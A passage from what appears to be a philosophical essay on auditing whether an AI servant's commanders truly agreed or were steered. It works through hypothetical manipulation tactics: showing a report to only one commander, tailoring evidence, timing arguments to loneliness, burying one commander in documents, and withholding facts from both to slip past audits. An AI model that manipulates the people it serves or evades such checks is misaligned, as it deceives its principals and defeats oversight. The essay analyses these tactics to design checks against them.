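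Yudkowsky goes much further and proposes that an AI serving humanity should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It should act where these extrapolated wishes agree. He uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain such a wish to the person as they are now. What Ben would want after reading the flight records is a short distance away, but what he would want after reflecting on humanity's future for fifty years might be very distant. Those fifty years might also be equally likely to lead him to any of several different wishes.

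Yudkowsky is wary of people making such claims about each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that should settle it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to act on Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests. He would let an AI go further, with safeguards. Distant extrapolated selves should have more power to stop an action than to demand one, and a young AI should stop and ask for help if the extrapolation becomes too chaotic.

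Those safeguards assume that the AI has no stake in the answer. A servant that needs Ada and Ben to agree would benefit from concluding that Ben's wiser self wants what Ada wants, and Ben could not check its extrapolation. It might tell him that he "really" wants 80, which is the kind of claim that made Lukes's critics uneasy.

It is also unclear what a correct extrapolation would permit. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticised the use of imagined agreements in political philosophy, writing that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". In one of his examples, a man who doesn't know the value of his painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. His willingness to sell on Monday is no reason to make him sell at that price on Wednesday.

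Dworkin was writing about John Rawls's theory of justice, in which the imagined parties know less than real people do, whereas an extrapolated Ben knows more than the real Ben. In both cases, the real people haven't agreed to anything. Dworkin allows an exception when a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and says the doctor may reasonably ask whether the man would consent to a transfusion. That exception doesn't cover Ben, because he is awake and the servant can ask him.

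Imagined agreement can still point to good reasons. Dworkin describes two poker players who discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One argues for abandoning the hand because the other would have agreed to that beforehand. The real argument is that abandoning it is fair, and the imaginary promise adds nothing. Fox (2014) observes in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract* that social contract theorists since Dworkin have mostly used hypothetical consent to justify principles and have avoided the question of how it could bind anyone. If a wiser Ben would have good reasons to choose 80, the servant can give the present Ben those reasons and let him decide.

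The next table shows scores for three of the earlier histories, on the assumption that Ben would have stayed at 20 without the servant, except where Ada persuades him herself. It omits ideal reflection because nobody can check what figure that would give.

| What happened | Final budget | Worth to Ben before | Worth to Ben now | Worth to Ben had the servant stayed silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The servant corrected Ben's error about the ships | 70 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
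| The servant manipulated Ben for a year | 80 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Ada persuaded Ben openly | 80 | 40 | 100 | 100 |

The original Ben objects to all of these outcomes because an even split would have been worth 70 to him, while the present Ben approves of them all. Imagining that the servant had stayed silent clears Ada, but it treats honest correction the same as manipulation. To tell them apart, a judge has to look at how Ben came to want what he wants.

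### How the preference arose

Philosophers of autonomy have asked when a desire is truly a person's own. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), observed that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. On this approach, Ben's wish for 80 is his own if he wants to be moved by it. This test would detect a manipulation that left him wanting 80 but wishing he didn't. A more thorough servant would also change his desire about that wish, and the test would then fail, because Frankfurt did not think it mattered how someone came to identify with a desire.

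John Christman argued in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that whether a desire is autonomous depends on its history. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it, provided this lack of resistance is not due to something that impaired their ability to reflect. A judge could apply this test by showing Ben the transcripts of his evenings with the servant. If he is appalled that it waited until he was lonely, the preference fails. If he is grateful, the judge still has to decide whether the servant's influence produced that gratitude. It would help to have asked Ben beforehand what he thought of such methods.

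A preference can also change without anyone manipulating it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster wrote about people who stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox who decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour. Elster called these adaptive preferences. They form unconsciously, unlike preferences that a person deliberately shapes to fit what is possible. If Ada refuses to sign anything below 80, Ben may gradually come to like 80, and the servant only has to let him keep thinking that nothing else is available.

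Elster suggested a partial test. If a person wants to do something and is free to do it or not, necessity cannot have shaped the want. A judge could ask Ben what figure he would name if Ada were sure to sign it. If he goes back to 20, he had probably adapted to her refusal. If he still says 80, he is less likely to have resigned himself to it, but he may still have been manipulated.

More recently, Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) applies these questions to AI and argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann provisionally judges a change by how far people direct it themselves and whether they can still slow, stop or reverse it. In one example, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, so he spends weeks listening until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because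 she joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion. Finley comes to love it after an algorithm recommends one jazz video after another, and Ammann finds this case unclear. Ben's evenings with the servant may be closest to Finley's case, because nobody makes him talk to the servant, but it chooses what he hears next.

Relying on a record risks the opposite wrong, preventing legitimate change. If the commanders held Ben to his original 20 for ever, they would deny him the chance to learn from Ada or from experience. Ammann also warns that when people express a value as a number, they tend to stop noticing whatever the number leaves out. Ben may start defending 20 because he wrote it down, and forget that he cared about Earth's rivers and had only guessed at a figure. This is another argument for recording his reasons and letting him revise the record when the servant isn't involved.

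### Measuring what deliberation would have done

A judge might get some outside help from studying how people change their minds when they discuss a question under fair conditions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses this idea to assess the influence of language models. Its standard is the deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

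The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls with a total of 2,460 participants. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, energy, voting and chatbot behaviour. They then recruited 4,088 other Americans and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three-quarters discussed one of the poll topics with their model. The rest, a control group, discussed travel.

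About 44% of the people who discussed a poll topic said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more in these conversations, and the link was statistically significant both for American policy and for chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues found no such link in the control group, so just chatting with an AI doesn't explain the link.

But the conversations with AI did not bring people closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the original polls but rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations, a rise not clearly different from the control group's. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear,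 though they did not confirm this.

Agreement between Ada and Ben may not be a sign of healthy discussion, even though deliberation reduced disagreement and ordinary chatbots did not. Those chatbots had no instruction to produce agreement. A servant that needed agreement would also bring its commanders closer together, so someone judging by how much disagreement fell might think it resembled a good deliberative poll more than the chatbots did.

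The essay *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* accepts that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, and it advises against using the benchmark as a training target. The benchmark also describes averages across many people, and Ben may be unusual. Still, a poll on space settlement could provide a rough comparison. If people who began near 20 typically moved to 30 after fair discussion, Ben's move to 80 would need an explanation.

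*The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) looked more closely at the link between people's reasons and their choices. It analysed a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a crude road in Australia's tropical far northeast. In 2000, twelve people spent four days considering the road's future. Before and after, they ranked five options that ranged from surfacing it with bitumen to closing it. They also sorted 42 statements about the road by how strongly they agreed with each.

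At the start, two jurors ranked closure first and seven ranked it last. By the end, seven ranked it first and nobody ranked it last. Niemeyer and Dryzek argue that the jury had undone earlier political persuasion, though from the figures alone one might suspect that somebody had manipulated the jurors. Campaigners had made emotive claims that erosion from the road was destroying coral reefs and that remote communities needed the road for access. At first, six jurors significantly shared an anxious outlook built around these two claims. After deliberation none did, and the jurors had become more concerned that the road would open the rainforest to development.

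To measure the change, Niemeyer and Dryzek calculated how closely each pair of jurors agreed on the 42 statements and how closely they agreed on the five options. If people's choices follow from their reasons, pairs who agree more on the statements should also agree more on the options. The correlation between the two kinds of agreement rose from −0.12, which is effectively none, before deliberation to 0.75 afterwards.

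The average correlation between jurors' rankings of the options also rose from 0.13 to 0.72, while for the statements it rose only from 0.45 to 0.52. Drawing on two case studies, Niemeyer (2011), in *The Emancipatory Effect of Deliberation*, concluded that deliberation mostly reconnects what people say they prefer with what they already care about. We can therefore ask whether 80 fits the concerns Ben recorded at the start better than 20 did. If Ben misjudged the ships, a higher figure does fit better. If he had his facts right and cared more about Earth, it doesn't, unless those concerns have changed too.

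The evidence comes from only twelve jurors, and Niemeyer and Dryzek do not treat it as conclusive. In later work, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues argue, against sceptics, that people have a latent ability to reason well about politics. Niemeyer and Dryzek's measure is harder to apply to the servant's commanders, because two people make only one pair, and one pair cannot show a correlation. Niemeyer and Dryzek also note that the measure is weakest when people agree strongly on both reasons and choices, which is what a thorough servant would bring about.

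In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer found that the attitudes of jurors considering an Australian environmental issue changed more while they were receiving information than during the formal discussion. If the servant prepares the briefing for Ada and Ben, it may cause most of the change in their preferences before they start to talk.

### Reaching a verdict on Ben

The baselines are more useful if the judge doesn't decide the case on any one of them alone. An objection from the present Ben should be enough to reopen the agreement, but his approval is not enough to clear it. An objection from the original Ben should start an inquiry but not decide its outcome, because he may have been wrong about the ships. An estimate of what Ben would have wanted without the servant helps show how surprising the change is. Anything the servant attributes to a wiser Ben should go to the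 real Ben as an argument.

On this approach, the corrected Ben has a good defence. He recorded the failure rate as his reason, and he can have someone else check the new figure. The Ben whom Ada persuaded can point to her arguments and to the months he had to think about them. The manipulated Ben has only his own sincere approval. If he also says that the servant gave him good arguments, the judge can't tell him from the others without knowing what the servant told him and Ada, and what it left out.

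## Checking who was told what

A servant can win Ben's signature without telling him anything false, by choosing who reads which true document. Economists who study committees have worked out how much a sponsor can gain this way, and a judge could use their models to decide what to look for.

### One report and two signatures

*Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) models a sponsor who wants a committee to approve a project. In the simplest version, the committee has two members, each with a veto. The sponsor holds a detailed report that can show a member whether the project would benefit or harm her. He can't forge it, but he decides who gets it. A servant that prefers any agreement to deadlock is in much the same position.

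Suppose a committee member gains *G* from an approved project that suits her, loses *L* from one that doesn't, and gets 0 if the committee rejects the project. Reading the report takes time and effort worth *c* to her. Let *p* be the chance, as she sees it, that the project suits her. If she reads the report and approves only if it shows that the project suits her, she can expect *pG* − *c*. If she approves without reading, she can expect *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Comparing these with each other and with 0 gives three thresholds.

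- Below *c*/*G*, she rejects the project, because good news is too unlikely to repay the reading.
- From *L*/(*G* + *L*) upwards, she approves unread if nobody offers her the report.
- From 1 − *c*/*L* upwards, she approves unread even with the report in front of her.

Between the lowest threshold and the highest, she reads the report if she can get it.

Suppose Ada and Ben are the committee, with a gain of 1, a loss of 1 and a reading cost of 0.1. The thresholds are then 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A plan has a 60% chance of benefiting Ada, a 40% chance of benefiting Ben and a 36% chance of benefiting both. If nobody reads the report, Ben refuses to sign, because his 0.4 chance of benefiting is below the 0.5 threshold.

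The servant therefore shows the report to Ada alone. She reads it, and 60% of the time she finds the plan suits her and approves. Ben knows she has read it. Plans that suit Ada are more likely to suit him too, so her approval raises his chance of benefiting to 0.36/0.6, or 60%. That is above 50%, so he signs without reading.

| Whom the plan benefits | How often | Only Ada reads | Only Ben reads | Both read |
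|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 36% | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Ada only | 24% | Approved, Ben harmed | Rejected | Rejected |
| Ben only | 4% | Rejected | Approved, Ada harmed | Rejected |
| Neither | 36% | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Total approved | | 60% | 40% | 36% |

Ben hasn't made a mistake, since he gains 0.12 on average and would get 0 from deadlock. But the plan harms him in 24% of all cases, or two out of every five that he signs. If he had also read the report whenever Ada approved, his average gain would have been 0.30, even after accounting for the effort of reading.

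Once Ada has read the report and liked it, she has a reason not to pass it on to Ben. She gains 1 if he signs without reading it, but only 0.6 on average if he reads it first. Caillaud and Tirole show that, for this reason, the sponsor can do just as well when members are free to share the report. They call the result fragile, since a member who was unsure after reading might want a second opinion. Still, a judge shouldn't assume that Ben has seen something merely because Ada was free to show it to him.

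Ada's approval is also useful to Ben only if she might have refused. If she had started with a 95% chance of benefiting, she wouldn't have bothered to read the report, and Ben would have learned nothing from her signature. So a judge should ask whether she read it, as well as whether she approved.

An extra veto can make approval more likely. Suppose a plan has an 8% chance of benefiting Ben. If he decided alone, he would reject it without reading the report, because reading is only worthwhile for him when that chance is at least 10%. Now suppose Ada must also approve the plan. She has a 15% chance of benefiting, and she always benefits when Ben does. She reads the report, and if she approves, Ben's chance of benefiting rises to about 53% and he signs. The plan now passes 15% of the time instead of never.

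The sponsor can sometimes do better by hiding who has read the report. Suppose Ada and Ben each have a 40% chance of benefiting, with a 28% chance that both do. Showing the report openly to one of them gets approval 40% of the time. The servant could instead choose secretly at random. Five times in seven, it gives the report to one of them and asks the other to sign without reading it. Two times in seven, it asks both to sign without reading it. A commander who has no report thinks the other probably has it, and is only just willing to sign. By Caillaud and Tirole's method, approval rises to about 57%, and in about half of the approvals nobody has read the report. Ada and Ben could defeat this scheme by asking each other, before they vote, whether they have seen the report.

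Unlike the sponsor in the basic model, a superintelligent servant would probably know what the report means for each commander. Caillaud and Tirole find that a sponsor with some private knowledge of the members' prospects can still use the same strategy. But the members may become suspicious whenever he withholds the report, and then he has to let more of them read it. Ben could adopt that suspicion as a policy, though he would have to stick to it when he was busy.

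### Evidence designed for each commander

The sponsor in that model can only show or withhold a report. A servant could design the evidence by choosing which tests to run and how easy each one is to pass. Bardhi and Guo, in *Modes of Persuasion Toward Unanimous Consent*, studied a sender with this power. Each voter cares about a different aspect of a project, and the aspects tend to be good or bad together. The sender doesn't know the results in advance, but chooses the tests and commits to them publicly. The voters know how the tests work and can read the results without effort.

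In one version, each voter's evidence depends only on the aspect she cares about. Bardhi and Guo give an example with three voters, in which the project has a 24% chance of being good for all of them, a 72% chance of being bad for all of them, and a 4% chance of being mixed. Their losses from a bad project would be 41, 40 and 39 times their gains from a good one, so all three are very demanding, the first slightly more than the others. The sender's best tests always pass a good aspect. When the aspect is bad, the first voter's test never passes it, but the second voter's passes it 61% of the time and the third's 64%.

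The sender gives the first voter an exact test because her approval then strongly influences the others. They know that her test is exact and that their aspects usually match hers, so they sign on evidence that would not otherwise have persuaded them. Bardhi and Guo call voters in her position "information guards". A sender never gives anyone an exact test when there are only two voters, and needn't when the aspects match very closely or hardly at all. In general, more demanding voters get better evidence.

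A judge who saves time by interviewing only the most sceptical commander could wrongly conclude that the servant treated everyone well. Even if it gave her excellent evidence, she may be the only commander with whom it had to be careful.

Tailored evidence isn't necessarily worse for the voters than the evidence in the other version of the model, where what each voter sees can depend on how the project affects everyone. That version gives the sender more freedom, and the most demanding voter never does better under it than with tailored evidence. A judge therefore shouldn't object merely because the servant told Ben about rivers and Ada about rockets. It is more worrying if what Ben hears about rivers depends on what Ada has learned about rockets.

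Weakening the unanimity rule makes that freedom much more dangerous. Suppose the builders get tired of deadlock and let the servant act when either of two commanders approves. Both would reject the plan if they had no further information. The servant now privately recommends approval or rejection to each of them, according to a scheme that they both know. It nearly always tells both to approve, however bad the plan is. The exceptions are rare, and it arranges them carefully:

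- If the plan is good for both, it tells only Ada to approve 1% of the time, and only Ben 1% of the time.
- If the plan is bad for both, it tells both to reject 1% of the time.
- Every other exception happens once in 10,000 cases.

When the servant tells Ada to approve, she reasons that her vote matters only if it has told Ben to reject. That combination is 100 times as likely when the plan is good for both as in any other situation, so she approves. Ben reasons the same way, so they approve 99% of the plans that are bad for both. If a bad plan would be so harmful that Ada still hesitated, the servant could use a smaller figure than 1%. Bardhi and Guo prove that a sender who needs fewer than all the votes can get as close to certain approval as it likes. The sender can't do this if the evidence is tailored.

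The commanders in this example are unusually logical, and real people may not reason only about the case in which their vote is decisive. But *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) describes a different model in which a sender has similar power. A politician needs just over half the votes, and everyone would vote for her if they thought it more likely than not that she was the better choice. At first they think there is a 40% chance that she is. If she really is better, she tells everyone so. If she isn't, she tells the same thing to a randomly chosen bare majority. A voter who receives the message knows it may be a lie, but he is also more likely to receive it when it is true. His estimate rises to about 57%, and she always wins. Unlike a servant that uses only true reports, she has to lie. Both models give the commanders a reason to keep the unanimity rule, even though it causes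 deadlocks.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

True information can also produce agreement by making the commanders expect different things from the same plan. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagined a poor country that could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group wants the old way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to end it. Everyone else values the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience, so they all want the bridge. Mongin called this spurious unanimity and argued that it gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge.

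Ada and Ben could reach the same kind of agreement over a trial base on Mars. Ada hopes that the base will grow into a permanent colony, and thinks this 90% likely. Ben doesn't want a colony. He thinks growth only 10% likely, and expects the base to fail and end the matter for a generation. Compared with no base, suppose growth is worth +1 to Ada and −1 to Ben, and failure is worth −1 to Ada and +1 to Ben. Their expected gains are:

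Ada: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

Ben: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8

Both of them sign eagerly. But if they shared a single probability *q* that the base would grow, Ada's expected gain would be 2*q* − 1 and Ben's would be 1 − 2*q*. These always sum to zero, so no value of *q* lets both of them expect to gain.

The people in Mongin's example formed their beliefs without help, but a servant could supply such beliefs. It could give Ada engineering studies that show how easily a base can expand, and give Ben the history of pilot projects that collapsed. Everything it gave them could be accurate. The resulting agreement would be spurious unanimity, which means that people agree on a plan because they have both opposed wishes and opposed beliefs about what the plan will do.

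*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) answers the possible objection that Ada and Ben are both adults and people make bargains like theirs every day. It compares two trades. In one, Alice prefers apples, Bob prefers bananas, and they swap. In the other, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is one-third, and they bet on it. The trades are mathematically identical, but Ann and Bill can't both be right about the price of oil, whereas tastes can't be mistaken.

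Agreement on a procedure can be spurious too. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes two camps that both support a two-thirds rule for deciding on an amendment, because each believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side. In the original budget dispute, the servant might propose an arbiter who will choose either 20 or 80. If Ada and Ben are each 90% sure of winning, each expects a score of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94. Both then prefer the arbiter to an even split, which would give each of them 70, although the arbiter's choice will leave one of them with 40.

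### The no-betting condition

Gilboa and colleagues turned this distinction into a test. A plan passes if everyone it affects prefers it to the alternative, given what they actually believe, and if there is also at least one shared belief under which they would all prefer it. For the second part, there must be probabilities *p*(*s*) for the possible outcomes *s* such that, for every commander *i*,

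Σ *p*(*s*) [*u*ᵢ(plan, *s*) − *u*ᵢ(alternative, *s*)] > 0.

Here *u*ᵢ is commander *i*'s score. The trial base fails the test, because no shared probability gives both of them a gain.

The test allows some agreements between people with different beliefs. In another of their examples, Agnes thinks her company has a 90% chance of making $10 million, but she can't risk the $1 million it needs. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he puts up the money in return for half the profit. Even at 30%, he can expect to gain $0.8 million. The deal suits Agnes whether the chance is 30% or 90%, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

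A judge can apply the second part without knowing what anyone believes, which is useful when the servant may have shaped those beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people involved, at least one outcome raises their weighted total score. With equal weights, the trial base leaves Ada and Ben's total unchanged whether it grows or fails, so it doesn't pass. The arbiter doesn't pass when compared with an even split, because the total is 140 either way. It passes easily when compared with deadlock, so the judge has to choose the alternative carefully.

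A plan can pass even if the agreement behind it isn't genuine. Suppose growth is worth 3 to Ada, and the other values stay the same. Ada now gains if *q* is above 25%, and Ben gains if it is below 50%. The plan passes because a shared belief of 40% would suit them both. But if all the evidence together points to 60%, Ben loses on average, and he can't see this only because the servant chose which documents to show him.

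The test also has a loophole, which Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone can make a bad plan pass by adding an unlikely outcome that would delight everybody. Suppose the servant points out that the base might discover a cure for ageing. Under a shared belief that makes the cure probable enough, both commanders gain, so the plan passes. The judge should therefore fix the list of outcomes before the servant argues for the plan.

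One stricter version requires the shared belief to lie between the beliefs that people actually hold, which closes the loophole if nobody takes the cure seriously. Another, suggested by Gayer, requires everyone to gain under each person's beliefs. The revised trial base would pass the first but not the second, because Ada would lose if Ben's estimate of 10% were right. But both versions depend on the commanders' actual beliefs, so a servant that shaped those beliefs could influence the result.

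The test is also harder to use when nobody can settle on a probability. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that spurious unanimity can persist even when two politicians accept the same set of possible beliefs. For example, Ada and Ben might both put the chance of growth between 10% and 90%, while Ada relies on the top of that range and Ben on the bottom. Gilboa and Samuelson, however, argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the original definition may be too narrow for people in this position. So a failed test is a reason to investigate, but it shouldn't settle the matter.

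### Pooling the evidence and asking again

Commanders can have the same goal and the same beliefs and still agree only because each knows half the facts. Suppose a ship has two pumps, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, and needs at least one of them to work. The servant inspects the ship and finds that both pumps have failed. It tells Ada only about the first pump and Ben only about the second. Each now thinks the ship is 90% likely to be safe, considers that good enough, and approves the launch. The plan passes the no-betting test even though the ship is certain to be lost.

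This example adapts one from Mongin, in which two people each draw a ball from an urn that holds only a few white ones. Each draws a white ball and keeps it secret. Both think it unlikely that the number of white balls drawn is even, because each assumes the other drew a black one. An observer who hears them agree can work out that both balls were white and that both people are therefore wrong. As *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) explains, Mongin and Pivato later named this problem "complementary ignorance".

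Mongin's two people would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers, but Ada and Ben might not. Before the inspection, each would have put the chance of a safe flight at 99%, so Ben can tell from Ada's figure of 90% that she has heard about a failed pump, but not whether it is the one he already knows about. They need to exchange their evidence as well as their conclusions.

This suggests a procedure for checking an agreement:

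1. **Compare.** Somebody other than the servant lists everything it showed or told each commander about the dispute, with dates, and marks the differences.
2. **Pool.** Each commander receives whatever the other received, in the same form, including the servant's answers to the other's questions.
3. **Ask again.** Each commander writes down separately whether they still support the plan, how likely they think its main outcomes are, and why. They exchange these answers and repeat the step until nothing changes.
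4. **Test any remaining disagreement.** If their probabilities still differ, the judge applies the no-betting condition, using the scores and the list of outcomes recorded at the start.

More than one round may be necessary. Mongin conjectured that for any fixed number of rounds, someone could construct a case in which the people involved would still be misled. In practice, two or three rounds would probably catch most problems, though that is a guess.

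The procedure changes the result in the cases above. Ben gets the report that only Ada had seen. His 60% is below the 90% at which he would sign without reading, so he reads, and the plans that would have harmed him no longer pass. Ada and Ben discover that both pumps have failed. In the trial base case, the engineering studies and the history of failures probably bring their estimates closer together, and one of them withdraws.

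The comparison depends on a record that the servant can't edit. If some of the material is confidential, a person both commanders trust could read both files and say whether either contains something that would matter to the other commander.

An agreement may collapse after pooling even if the servant didn't set out to produce it. Ada may have asked about engineering and Ben about history, and the servant may simply have answered them. The commanders should still withdraw the order, because at least one of them no longer supports it. To determine whether the servant selected the facts in order to produce agreement, the judge would need to look at more than one dispute.

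### When nobody could read everything

The obvious objection is that a superintelligence will know far more than any commander can read, so it has to leave out nearly everything, and its choice of what to tell the commanders will always affect what they decide. If all selection counts as engineering, no agreement reached with the servant's help could be genuine.

The premise is true, and full disclosure would not help. In Caillaud and Tirole's model, nobody reads the report if reading it takes too much effort, and they note that if members force a sponsor to communicate, the sponsor can explain badly or overload them with information. In the example with Ada and Ben, once Ada has approved, Ben reads the report only if the effort is below 0.4. The servant could give Ada a clear ten-page summary that takes an effort of 0.1 to read, and give Ben the full ten thousand pages, which take 0.45.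 Ben would have access to everything and would still sign without reading it. This is why, in the pooling step, each commander should receive material in the same form as the other.

An honest adviser also leaves most things out, but not based on whether they would help Ada and Ben agree. The commanders can ask for something close to this by agreeing beforehand on how the servant should choose what to tell them. They might tell it to show each of them whatever is most likely to change that person's decision, in either direction, and to give both the same summary of the main facts. They can't easily verify that it has followed the rule, but they will at least have something to check it against.

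The commanders could have an auditor take a random sample, after each dispute, of relevant facts that the servant knew and left out. The auditor would work out whether each fact would have brought the commanders closer together or moved them further apart. If honest omissions are equally likely to do either, the chance that at least 18 out of 20 would have moved them apart is about 1 in 5,000. That assumption may be wrong for some disputes, so the auditor should compare the result with omissions in cases where the servant didn't need the commanders to agree. The auditor also needs access to what the servant knew, and a servant that can hide facts from the commanders may be able to hide them from the auditor too.

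### What pooling misses

Pooling reveals differences between what the commanders know, so it can't reveal anything the servant kept from both of them. If the servant had mentioned neither pump, Ada and Ben would each have thought the ship 99% likely to be safe, and their files would have been identical. A servant that expects the check therefore has a reason to prefer withholding the same facts from both commanders.

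The servant might also give both commanders the same information, chosen so that they stop looking for more. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) models a lobbyist who can do this to a committee. Members can investigate for themselves, but that takes effort, and the lobbyist gives them all the same public information, which makes further investigation seem not worth the trouble. Since they were all told the same thing, they would learn nothing by comparing what they were told.

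Bardhi and Guo find a related limit. When approval must be unanimous, their sender does just as well even if every voter can see what the others received. Ben's vote matters only if Ada approves, so if he is sensible, he has already assumed that her evidence was favourable, and he learns nothing new by seeing it. Pooling helped in the earlier example because Ben could read Ada's report and learn what the plan meant for him. It doesn't help if the servant designed the tests so that no such report exists. The judge then has to ask which tests the servant could have run but didn't.

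Finally, pooling doesn't reveal a change in what a commander values. Suppose the servant has spent a year getting Ben to want 80 units for settlement. Even if he and Ada exchange every document they have, he will still want 80. The no-betting test doesn't detect the change either if the judge uses Ben's present scores, because both commanders now gain 30 points over an even split. If the judge uses the scores Ben recorded before the dispute, the agreement fails the test, but it would also fail if Ada had persuaded him openly, so the judge still has to find out how the change came about.

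## Checking how each commander was moved

Suppose the judge has complete transcripts of the year in which Ben came to want 80 units for settlement. Every factual claim in them is true, and Ada has read every transcript. The judge still has to decide whether the servant persuaded Ben or manipulated him, and philosophers disagree about how to distinguish the two.

### Four accounts of manipulation

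The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main accounts of manipulation, and each of them gets some cases wrong. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people do not notice and could not easily notice. This fits a servant that waits until Ben is lonely before it mentions the colony, because he notices the conversation but not the timing. It doesn't fit nagging, because the servant hides nothing if it brings up the budget at every breakfast until Ben gives in. Some writers reply that a manipulator hides the intention, but a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about that too.

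On another account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal messages but leaves out guilt trips, which give the victim something to reason about. If it instead covers any influence that works on something other than reason, it condemns too much. A smoker may learn nothing new from a graphic picture of what smoking does to the lungs, but few people would call the picture manipulation. Ada might likewise show Ben a film about a dying planet that only makes him take seriously a danger he had already admitted.

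On the trickery account, a manipulator leads someone into a false belief, an unfitting emotion or misplaced attention, as Iago does to Othello. This account covers evidence that is true but lopsided. If the servant tells Ben so many true stories about extinct species that he thinks of little else, his attention is misplaced. But the account doesn't cover charm that works without a trick. Ben might agree to 80 just to please a servant whose company he enjoys. Supporters of the account also disagree about whose standards count. Some say that a manipulator must think the reasons he offers are bad, so a servant that sincerely but wrongly thought its arguments were good would not be manipulating anyone.

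The last account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. This account covers nagging and sulking but not Iago's methods, since he can ruin Othello without pressing him. Most people who write about pressure accept this and treat pressure as only one form of manipulation.

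Michael Klenk suggests looking at the manipulator's attitude instead. In his view, manipulators are careless about whether their methods show people real reasons to do what the manipulator wants. This describes the servant unusually well, because a servant that chooses its words by whether they lead to agreement may use a good argument one evening and flattery the next, without malice in either case. But the judge can't observe that attitude directly.

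The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion "contentious" in practice. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) gives one reason: many conversations contain both. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes the same mixture as likely from any person or AI system instructed to change someone's opinion. A year of Ben's evenings would probably contain hundreds of fair arguments as well as the bad parts. The philosopher Anne Barnhill advises people making practical decisions to worry less about the definition. They can identify the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem.

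The judge has to decide whether the agreement is genuine, which is a separate question from whether it was worth getting. The servant might defend itself by pointing out that the deadlock was harmful and the agreement is good. But influence can be manipulative even when its purpose is good, as Klenk (2025) points out in *The Ethics of Generative AI*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who manipulates a friend out of returning to an abusive partner. That may be the right thing to do, although an honest way of helping her would have been better.

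### Telling the commander how it was done

One way to test for manipulation without defining it is to ask whether the influence would still work if Ben knew exactly how the servant had changed his mind, and whether the servant would be content for him to know. The philosopher Alan Strudler described manipulation in a similar way, as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it.

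The correction about the ships passes easily. The servant can tell Ben that it showed him the flight records because he had the failure rate wrong, and he will find the records just as convincing. The year of evenings does badly. If Ben learned why the servant had chosen his loneliest nights, he would probably feel "played", as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* puts it.

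The question about the servant's contentment matters because some influences may still work after they are disclosed. Patients seem to choose an operation more often when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die, and knowing about this effect may not free anyone from it. The servant could tell Ben that 299 ships in 300 arrive, or that one in 300 is lost. It has to word the figure somehow, and some writers think that this excuses choosing the wording for its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample, in which a man on a crowded subway train is bound to bump into people and uses this to bump a rival for a job out of the door. A servant with nothing to hide could give Ben both wordings.

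*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that includes something like a disclosure test. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Their belief rose by an average of 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then told them that the model had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending nearly 6 points below where it had started, so the influence did not survive the debriefing. But because the debriefing combined disclosure with arguments against the theory, we can't tell how much the disclosure did by itself. The debriefing also dealt with false claims, which people can presumably disown more easily than true statements made at well-chosen moments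 over a year.

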